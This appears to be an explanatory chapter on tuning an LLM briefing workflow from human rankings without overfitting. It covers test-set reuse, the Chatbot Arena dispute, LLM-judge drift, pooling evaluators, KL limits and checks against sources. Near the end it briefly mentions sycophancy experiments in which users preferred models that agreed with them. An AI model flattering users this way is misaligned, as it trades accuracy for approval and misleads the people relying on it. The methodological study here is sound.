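Suppose the colleague tries ten prompt edits on the same 20 test subjects, and none makes a real difference. If the results are independent, the best-scoring edit will win 13.4 of its 20 comparisons on average, or 67%. By choosing that edit, he selects for luck on those particular subjects, even though he hasn't trained anything on the test rows.

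The problem gets worse when one result influences the next edit. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a holdout set, meaning data set aside for testing, gives an accurate estimate only if the model is independent of it. A team loses that independence once it changes its model because of a holdout score. Hardt's example is a company that repeatedly tests improvements on the same internal benchmark, which is very close to what the colleague is doing.

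Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated the effect with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and assigned labels by the equivalent of a coin toss, so no method could have a true accuracy above 50%. They kept variables that correlated with the labels in both the training set and the holdout set, then combined 500 of them into a simple classifier, which was over 63% accurate on the holdout set. The error occurred even though each set had 10,000 examples.

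Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from each test. If the holdout result is close to the training result, the algorithm just confirms the training result. Otherwise, it returns the holdout result with random noise added. According to Hardt, the number of times a team can safely use the holdout grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size, so doubling the size allows about four times as many uses.

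In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in a workflow much like the briefing one. An automatic optimiser rewrote the prompts of an AI system that searches a collection of documents and writes reports with citations, and LLM judges scored the reports. On the 24 tasks used to choose among seven versions of the prompts, the score rose from 0.672 to 0.874. On 500 tasks about other topics, it rose from 0.702 to 0.781. The improvement carried over to the other topics, but was only about two fifths as large.

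Nearly half of the winning prompt was answers memorised from the training questions. They did not raise its reward even on those questions, so the researchers attribute the gap to choosing among versions using few tasks and a noisy judge. A team that saw only the gap might well have blamed the memorised answers.

Reusing validation data doesn't always do much harm. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) reports that on one easy task, every prompt scored perfectly on both the validation and the holdout data, so no prompt could be chosen because of a lucky score. On a harder task with made-up labels, prompts that contained more of the validation examples scored too well on validation and poorly on the holdout. The colleague would cause the same problem if he pasted winning drafts from the test into the prompt as examples.

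*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) cites evidence from image recognition, where researchers had reused two test sets for years. When another team built new versions of both in the same way, accuracy was 3% to 15% lower on one and 11% to 14% lower on the other, mostly because the new pictures differed from the old ones rather than because of the reuse. The original test sets contain at least 10,000 pictures each, so this result offers little reassurance to someone with 20 rows.

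In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) offer a stricter way to reuse a test set. They explain that a team may accept a useless change because it picks the luckiest of several candidates, runs many tests, or designs later candidates in response to earlier results. Using fresh data in every round would remove only the third problem. Their method, REUSE, returns only a decision to accept or reject, so later candidates can depend on the test data only through past decisions. It sets its threshold to allow for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred.

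In round t, after p accepted changes and with one candidate per round, the allowed chance of error is

0.05 / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)],

where 0.05 is the chance of any false acceptance over the whole process, and C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which p of the earlier rounds had accepted changes. Ignoring a share that REUSE reserves for estimating the size of the gains, the new version would have to win 16 of 20 pairs in the first round. By the tenth round, it would need 18 wins if the colleague had accepted no changes, and all 20 if he had accepted two. Twenty rows can't support many rounds of tuning with this kind of guarantee.

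Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a system that repeatedly modified a program for classifying forest cover over 200 rounds, using 2,000 or 10,000 test examples. None of the changes accepted with REUSE were false improvements, compared with up to 20.7% with other methods. The final performance was almost as good as with the best alternative.

If the analyst judged the test, she would find it hard to follow the rule about returning only a decision, because she also writes the weekly remarks. If she notices a flaw in a test draft on Tuesday, she may mention it on Friday. The committee member can keep the two roles apart more easily.

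Another approach evaluates the whole procedure of tuning and choosing instead of the winning prompt. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this by repeatedly splitting the benchmark items. For the colleague, the simplest version is to choose among his ten edits using one set of subjects, then run the winner once on 20 new subjects.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn these votes into a leaderboard. Since users keep asking new questions, the leaderboard should be harder to overfit than a fixed test.

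Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its Llama 4 release. Even if all the versions were equally good, the highest measured score would tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best of ten useless prompt edits appears to win 67% of the time. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

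To test the effect, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059. On this scale, a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1, so the 17-point gap between the identical copies gives the higher-scoring one an expected win rate of only about 52%.

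Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, replied that the identical models' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company that can publish the higher score benefits from noise. Arena also said that any company could test several versions and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Willison criticised Arena's first response for not addressing companies that test dozens of versions and publish only the best.

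Singh and colleagues and Arena also disagree about how much testing several versions raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues' paper gives inconsistent results from its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimates that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, equivalent to a win rate of 51.6%, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. Arena promised to label a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes after release, if the company had tested more than 10 versions at once.

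New votes correct for luck but not for voters' tastes, because they come from the same kind of voter. If one of the 27 versions was chattier and Arena's users liked that, its advantage would persist however many new votes came in. Arena says that any substantial gain must come from real improvements to the model, but this follows only if whatever its voters prefer counts as an improvement.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the website. The model won 23.5% of comparisons when trained with no Arena data and 49.9% with 70% Arena data. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Arena points out that an LLM judged the ArenaHard comparisons, so they aren't evidence about human votes. The model may also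 have become more helpful on everyday questions, which MMLU wouldn't measure. The result is ambiguous for the same reason as the third row of the table, in which judges prefer the new version but an outside measure doesn't improve.

### Did the system change, or the judge?

When an LLM judge scores the briefings, a sudden drop in scores may mean that the briefings got worse or that the provider updated the judge's model. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes distinguishing the two with a fixed set of anchor items, which people score before monitoring begins. The current judge then rescores one of these items at regular intervals, and the monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones. Changes to the workflow can't affect the anchor items, so if the gap changes, the judge has changed.

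A second monitor watches the scores of new outputs. If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is "none". If only the second monitor does, the verdict is "system". If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the second monitor does, the verdict is "judge".

The alarms work like a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each item is a bet that something has changed. If nothing has, the bets are fair, and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone looks. Ordinary significance tests lose their limit on false alarms when people repeat them after every new result. Li found that one common method of this kind raised false alarms in 75% of runs where nothing had changed.

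The analyst could check her old-against-new pairs every week in the same way. She multiplies the stake by 1.2 each time the new version wins and by 0.8 each time it loses, and stops if the stake reaches 20. If the new version's true win rate is 60%, reaching 20 would take about 150 pairs on average, and at 80% it would take about 30. The subjects must be new each time, and the old version must stay frozen.

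Li tested the method on two real changes to a judge. One was a switch to a different Gemini model, which gave slightly higher scores. With 200 anchors and one rescored for every five new items, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 new items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. The method never attributed this change to the system, but that was partly because the system monitor detects only falling scores.

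The other change was a stricter scoring prompt, which does push scores down. On the first dataset, with its widest time window, the method gave the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs. The system had also got worse in half of those runs, but Li still counts "judge" as correct because, Li argues, the system alarm can't be trusted until someone has checked the judge. A team would still have to look for the second problem afterwards.

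Using too few anchors can lead to the wrong conclusion. In a test with an artificially harsh judge, the method with the smaller set attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs where only the judge had changed. Li also warns that human scores on the anchors can become outdated. If the committee now wants shorter briefings, a judge that still matches January's human scores is applying an old standard.

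The method is less conclusive when the judge is a person, because the workflow's drafts may have changed the analyst's standards. Her verdicts on the anchor pairs can show that her standards have changed, but not why. As a partial check, the committee member can judge the same pairs in January and April without reading the weekly briefings in between. If both people's verdicts shift toward shorter drafts, the committee's needs have probably changed. If only the analyst's verdicts shift, the drafts she has been reading are a more likely cause.

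## What keeps the system from drifting further than intended?

Each safeguard limits some kinds of drift but does little about others. Extra evaluators dilute one person's taste, for example, but the briefings can still lose their caveats if nobody opens the sources. Safeguards also take time or slow down changes that everyone wants. If the analyst is the only reader, the tuning is meant to move the briefings toward her taste, so she mainly needs the checks on accuracy. The other safeguards matter when the briefings go to the committee.

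### One evaluator or several?

Hamel Husain, the consultant behind hamel.dev, recommends having one principal expert, partly to keep scores consistent. He also argues that somebody has to set the standard, and that an expert who helped shape the system feels some ownership of it. His site's *AI Evals*, written with Shreya Shankar, the first author of the EvalGen study, calls this person a "benevolent dictator". It warns that several evaluators can cause conflict and paralysis, and that a product may be too broad if it takes five experts to judge one output. It makes exceptions for organisations that are large or work across several domains or cultures.

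Husain's guide says that an invested expert is more likely to approve of the AI in the end. This helps a team get its product accepted, but it makes the expert's approval weaker evidence that the product is good.

Using several evaluators can reduce drift because their tastes partly cancel out. Suppose four people with equally strong but unrelated tastes score the 20 drafts in the earlier example, and the workflow forwards the draft with the highest average score. All four respond to the same quality, so its variance stays at 1. Averaging divides the variances of taste and noise by four, from 0.5 to 0.125 each. The average scores then have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.12, so the winning draft scores about 2.09 above the mean. Quality contributes 1.67 of this, and taste and noise contribute 0.21 each.

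| Evaluators | Quality gained | Each evaluator's taste gained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 1.67 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.78 | 0.09 |

The analyst loses very little when four people choose the winning draft. If she scored that draft again, she would give it 1.88 on average, compared with 1.98 for one she had picked alone. A committee member whose taste is unrelated to that of the four evaluators gains 0.35. Adding just a second evaluator gives more than half of the improvement that four would give.

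Some of the gain comes from having more scores. But if the analyst scored every draft on four separate days, which would take the same number of hours, she would reduce only the noise, and the winner would gain 1.46 in quality and 0.73 in taste.

The closest evidence for briefings comes from *Better Together*, a study in which people graded analytic reports against the US intelligence community's written standards. A single rater's reliability was "poor", while groups of at least three were "good" or better, and a group of 15 was almost perfectly reliable. The reports were fairly simple and self-contained, so individual raters might well agree even less about harder ones.

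Three raters aren't always enough. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* reports how reliably three people scored AI-written answers about recovery from back surgery. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers. For accuracy it was 0.25 with one rater and 0.50 with the average of three, and for relevance it rose only from 0.15 to 0.35. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

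k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

By this formula, relevance would need 17 raters to reach 0.75. The analyst's example starts at r = 0.5, so four evaluators are enough to reach 0.8.

Averaging doesn't remove a bias that the evaluators share. Suppose half of the variance in each person's taste comes from a liking for brevity that all four have and the committee doesn't. With one evaluator, the winning draft gains 0.33 units of this shared liking, and with four it gains 0.39. The gain rises because averaging reduces the influence of individual tastes and noise, so the shared liking has more effect on which draft wins. The evaluators would also agree with each other more, with a correlation of 0.63 instead of 0.5, and the team could easily mistake this for better judgement. Adding an evaluator who does a different job therefore helps more than adding another analyst who works to the same deadlines.

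The two positions overlap. Husain's guide says that the principal expert may be someone who represents the target users, so a committee member could be a better choice than the analyst. *AI Evals* also lets the principal expert take input from others. One person can therefore be responsible for decisions about the prompt while several people supply the rankings. That seems the best arrangement for shared briefings, although each extra evaluator adds up to an hour of work a week.

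### When an average suits nobody

A larger group doesn't help if its members need different briefings. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as an effort to represent or mediate people's differing values instead of averaging them into one target.

Adding a new option can also change which existing option has the best average rank. Suppose ten readers rank three styles, A, B and C, where C is a bland middle style. Six rank them A, C, B and four rank them B, C, A, so A has the best average rank, 1.8, and C is second with 2.0. Now the workflow also produces D, a slightly worse copy of C, which everyone ranks just below C. The six now rank A, C, D, B and the four rank B, C, D, A. A's average rank is now 2.2 and C's is still 2.0, so C wins, even though no reader ranks it first and six of the ten prefer A to it.

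Bradley-Terry scores can do the same. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with enough data and a free choice of score for each output, the fitted scores order outputs by how often each beats a randomly drawn alternative. This is a version of the Borda count, an old voting rule that favours outputs most people find acceptable. Its critics have long complained that it rewards blandness. Near-copies make this problem worse, and they are common because language models tend to write the same answer in several wordings. The colleague can remove them before anyone ranks the drafts. A bland compromise may still be right for a committee that has to work from one document.

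If readers don't have to share a document, the workflow can write different versions for them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested this idea with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person, trained several methods on the comparisons, and used ratings they had held back to measure satisfaction. Two of the methods, which learned a single mix of coffees for everyone, raised average satisfaction above that of an equal mix of the four but lowered it for several groups.

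The researchers also looked at the worst-served group in each run. They divided the satisfaction that group would get from its own best mix by the satisfaction the method gave it, so 1 is a match and higher is worse. The two methods that learned one mix for everyone averaged 1.25 and 1.28, worse than the 1.12 for an equal mix, which involved no learning. A method that used people's group membership averaged 1.08. The researchers chose the groups partly for their unusual preferences, so that method's advantage could be smaller for other groups.

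For the briefings, this could mean a short version for the analyst and a fuller one for the committee. Following her taste would then be part of the task for her version and wouldn't affect the committee's. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* accepts the case against a single average but argues for a non-negotiable "objective floor" beneath people's preferences, even though it would rule out many of their actual preferences. With such a floor, both versions would keep the caveat about the single quarter's data.

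Votes also leave out how much people care. If nine committee members find caveats slightly tedious and one can't do her job without them, Style B, which includes the caveats, loses nine to one, even when her benefit outweighs all their irritation. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, prove that with one comparison per person, no method can always avoid this kind of mistake, however many people it asks. Even if people pick the best possible output over the worst one 99.3% of the time, the best option can be worth about 2.5 times as much, on average, as the one the method finds. This is a worst case with many options, but it shows why a remark such as "I have to defend this estimate to the auditors" can be more useful than another vote.

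Averaging can also tempt evaluators to exaggerate. If the analyst knows that another evaluator favours B, she can rank every B draft last. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this temptation. Its main example is random dictatorship, which picks one evaluator at random and follows that person's ranking. A small team could easily pick someone this way each week, but each choice would then gain 1.32 units of quality instead of 1.67. Averaging is probably better for colleagues who trust each other.

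### Written criteria and reasons

A written reason beside a rank lets other people see a preference before it becomes an instruction. If the analyst writes "opens with the recommendation, so the committee can decide in the meeting", a committee member can say whether that is true. If she writes only "reads better", the colleague should treat the preference as hers until somebody else shares it. Written reasons mainly limit system drift, while a dated list of criteria also shows criteria drift.

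A group of evaluators is also more useful when they give reasons for their rankings. If four people each have an independent 25% chance of noticing a missing caveat, there is a 68% chance that at least one will. If only one does, that person's low rank may disappear in the average, but a remark such as "doesn't say the estimate rests on one quarter" can change the other three rankings.

Written criteria don't guarantee agreement. In *Better Together*, single raters were unreliable even with a detailed rubric. The study found the criteria ambiguous and possibly incomplete, and warned that users might see them as favouring "process" over "deep quality". Kraus and Kroll, however, advise against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively, because rigid rules can stop people from using their real-world understanding.

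The main objection to fixed criteria is that they prevent evaluators from learning. *AI Evals* gives the example of a support assistant that follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human. A rubric based on the policy would pass all of these conversations, and a reviewer may realise how much the policy frustrates customers only after reading several. The guide therefore advises teams to review some outputs before writing a detailed rubric, since reviewers busy checking items may overlook everything else. The study of dietitians and teachers instead recommended writing criteria before seeing any outputs.

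The analyst can still start with a short list, as long as she keeps an open column for remarks and revises the list only between rounds. Each revision would need a date, an example and a sentence about how it helps the reader. If she has learned something real, these rules delay the change by a week at most.

When evaluators disagree, hamel.dev suggests that they first judge the same outputs separately, then discuss which part of the criteria caused the difference and what rule would settle the next case. If they still disagree, the principal expert decides and records why. This works well when the criterion was unclear. If the disagreement is about taste, the process turns the expert's taste into a rule, though everyone can read that rule and object to it.

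An evaluator's written reasons offer less protection against drafts that only look good. Someone won over by a confident tone will probably write "clear and well argued" without mentioning the tone. Each reason takes only a minute to write, but someone still has to check the drafts against their sources.

### Limits on how far the workflow moves

A KL penalty or a cap on prompt edits slows movement toward the analyst's taste, but it slows improvement too. How much it helps depends on which of her preferences are stronger. Suppose half of the starting model's drafts cite the original report and half are in style A. The analyst prefers well-sourced drafts 80% of the time and style A drafts 60% of the time. If we treat the two traits separately, the formula for KL-penalised training gives these shares:

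| β | Well-sourced drafts | Style A drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 55% |
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 84% |

Loosening the penalty from β = 0.5 to 0.25 adds about 5 points of good sourcing and 14 of style A. A moderate limit therefore keeps most of the improvement and avoids much of the drift, but only because her preference for good sourcing is stronger. If she were more consistent about brevity than about sources, the change under the same limit would mostly be toward her taste.

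A limit on how far the system can move from its starting model can even make the result worse. Gölz and colleagues construct an example with three options, A, B and C. Most people like C best, find A slightly useful and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. The evaluators compare A and B almost entirely with C, and B scores higher than A because its few supporters always choose it over C. Without a limit, the system would move to C and most people would be happy. But the starting model hardly ever writes C, so the KL limit keeps the system from moving there. It moves to B instead, which is much worse than A on average.

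The example is extreme, but it suggests that the analyst should rank drafts of the kinds the workflow is allowed to produce. If the prompt has to keep briefings above 400 words, her opinions about 200-word drafts are a poor guide to which longer draft is better.

With hand-edited prompts, the colleague can instead allow one edit a week and then check how much the drafts have changed. The limit also makes it easier to find the edit that caused a problem, but it doesn't stop ten small edits from adding up to a large change.

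Restarting from the original prompt lets the colleague leave out accumulated instructions that nobody can now justify. Restarts also helped in the four-round experiment with small language models. The colleague might lose a useful phrase that got in by accident, so he should compare the restarted prompt with the current one before switching.

He should base the rewrite on both old and new rankings, since pooling them gave the best results in the same experiment. He should give the old rankings less weight only if the committee's needs have changed.

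Reference data stops one style from taking over completely. Here it would be a set of good briefings from outside the workflow, some of which would go into every prompt as examples. A committee member is a better choice than the analyst to select them. The set should include both styles and be updated when the task changes.

### Keeping rejected styles in view

The analyst can't reconsider a style she never sees. Recommender systems have the same problem, since a film the system never shows can't get the clicks that would correct its low score. If style B falls to 1% of the workflow's drafts, a week's batch of 20 has an 82% chance of containing none.

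Lock-in happens when the workflow's drafts shape the person's taste, and the person's rankings then tune the workflow further toward that taste. Deliberately including some drafts in other styles works against this. These alternatives should be more than reworded copies of the current favourite. The original version of the workflow should write them, because a version tuned for months toward style A may write style B badly, and the person would then rank those drafts low for their poor writing rather than their style.

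Brodkey and colleagues' method includes a simple rule for choosing what to show, which pairs an output that the current system is likely to produce with one drawn at random from the rest. With m options, the number of comparisons needed for a given guarantee grows with m − 1 under this rule and with m(m − 1)/2 when both outputs are random. For six options, those values are 5 and 15.

The measured advantage was smaller. In tests with moderately noisy choices, the worst-served coffee group had an average ratio of 1.093 under this rule and 1.105 with random pairs. In a second experiment, where a language model playing different personas rated six answers to a question, the figures were 1.059 and 1.103. These results suggest that showing random alternatives needn't slow learning, but they don't show that people will reconsider a rejected style, because the simulated people's preferences never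 changed.

*AI Evals* recommends keeping some randomly chosen outputs in every batch to catch failures that the team's existing checks can't find. If an LLM judge decides which drafts the analyst sees, she won't see the ones it undervalues, so she can't correct those errors.

Judging two extra pairs a week, each with a style A and a style B draft on the same subject, would take her about 12 minutes. After ten weeks she would have judged 20 pairs, enough to detect a strong preference but not a mild one. The extra work would fall mainly on her, since the committee doesn't need to receive the experimental drafts.

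### Checks against sources and outcomes

All the safeguards so far rely on somebody's opinion of the text, so they can fail when a bad draft reads well. Checks against sources and outcomes can catch such drafts.

*RLHS* (2025) describes an attempt to build such a check into training. In ordinary RLHF, an evaluator has to guess how useful an answer will turn out to be, so a misleading answer can win approval. RLHS instead simulates what happens after the user acts on the answer, then collects feedback. Models trained this way served users' underlying interests better than models trained on immediate feedback. But a language model simulated the consequences, so the method can only be as good as that model's predictions. A small team could borrow the idea by asking the committee about a briefing a month later, when members know whether it prepared them for the questions that came up.

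Real outcomes are slow and often ambiguous. A forecast about a subsidy may take a year to prove right or wrong, and a good briefing can contain a forecast that fails. Hamel.dev recommends product measures such as revenue or the number of active users for tracking long-term progress, because a team's own tests change too often to be comparable. These measures are sensible for a commercial product, but they can also reward flattery. Participants in the sycophancy experiments said they were more likely to return to the model that agreed with them. For the briefings, it would be better to count corrections the committee had to issue, or questions that the sources answered but the briefing didn't.

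Checking drafts against their sources works much faster. In the earlier example, where the analyst noticed only 25% of missing caveats, the share of drafts without the caveat rose from 50% to 89% in ten rounds. If the colleague checked the sources, caught half of the omissions the analyst missed, and moved those drafts to the bottom of the ranking, drafts without the caveat would win only 30% of comparisons instead of 60%. Their share would fall to about 1% in ten rounds. The check can miss some omissions and still work, as long as drafts without the caveat lose more often than they win.

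Checking all 20 drafts would take the colleague about five hours, but the workflow can make this quicker. *AI Evals* suggests that an AI system for writing medical reports first show the doctor the facts it has extracted, each linked to its source, so that the doctor can correct them before the system writes the report. The briefing workflow could likewise list its figures and caveats beside the passages they came from. That would help the colleague find errors in the list, but he would still have to search the rest of the sources for anything the workflow left out.

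### A routine for the briefing workflow

Each week, the workflow writes four drafts on each of five subjects, three from the current version and one from the saved original. The colleague replaces near-copies, shuffles the drafts and hides the LLM judge's grades so they can't influence anyone's ranking.

| Who | Weekly task | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Ranks the four drafts on each subject and gives a reason for the best and the worst | 70 minutes |
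| Three other evaluators | Rank the drafts on two of the subjects, chosen at random, with reasons where they feel strongly | At least 24 minutes each |
| Colleague | Checks the top draft on each subject against its sources and moves it to the bottom if it has a serious error or omission | 75 minutes |
| Colleague | Makes at most one style edit and records its date, the reason and the rankings behind it | A few minutes |

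This takes more than three and a half hours in total, compared with one hour for the analyst's original ranking. If that is too long, the team should cut the number of subjects before cutting the source check.

The colleague fixes factual problems immediately. He makes a style edit to the committee's version only if at least two of the other three evaluators lean the same way as the analyst. If only she wants the change, it goes into her own version.

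Each month, the colleague rewrites the original prompt using all the rankings and the log of edits. He then runs the blind test, comparing the new version with the original on 20 fresh subjects. The analyst and a committee member who doesn't do the weekly ranking each spend about two hours judging the pairs. The analyst also judges the anchor pairs again and compares her current criteria with her first list. *AI Evals* reports that teams typically do a full review every two to four weeks and suggests reviewing at least 100 fresh outputs each time. The weekly rankings cover about 80 drafts a month, which is close enough for a small team.

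Tuning should stop if the analyst still prefers the new version but the source check shows that it has become less complete or less accurate. For caveats, a workable threshold is that, among the 20 subjects, those that lost an important caveat outnumber those that gained one by at least four. If six subjects changed, and each was equally likely to gain or lose a caveat, the threshold would be met by chance about 11% of the time. This false alarm rate is higher than researchers usually accept, but a pause does little harm because the team can keep using the last version that passed. The colleague should find the edit that caused the loss before anyone ranks another batch.

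A weak result from the committee member calls for a smaller response, because 20 pairs are too few to reliably detect a mild preference. If she chooses the original in most pairs, the colleague should stop making style edits to the committee's version and ask her why. If neither she nor the analyst can tell this month's version from last month's, and the source checks show no improvement, another month of ranking would mostly fit the workflow to taste and noise. The team could then stop the weekly ranking and keep only the source checks until the task or the model changes.
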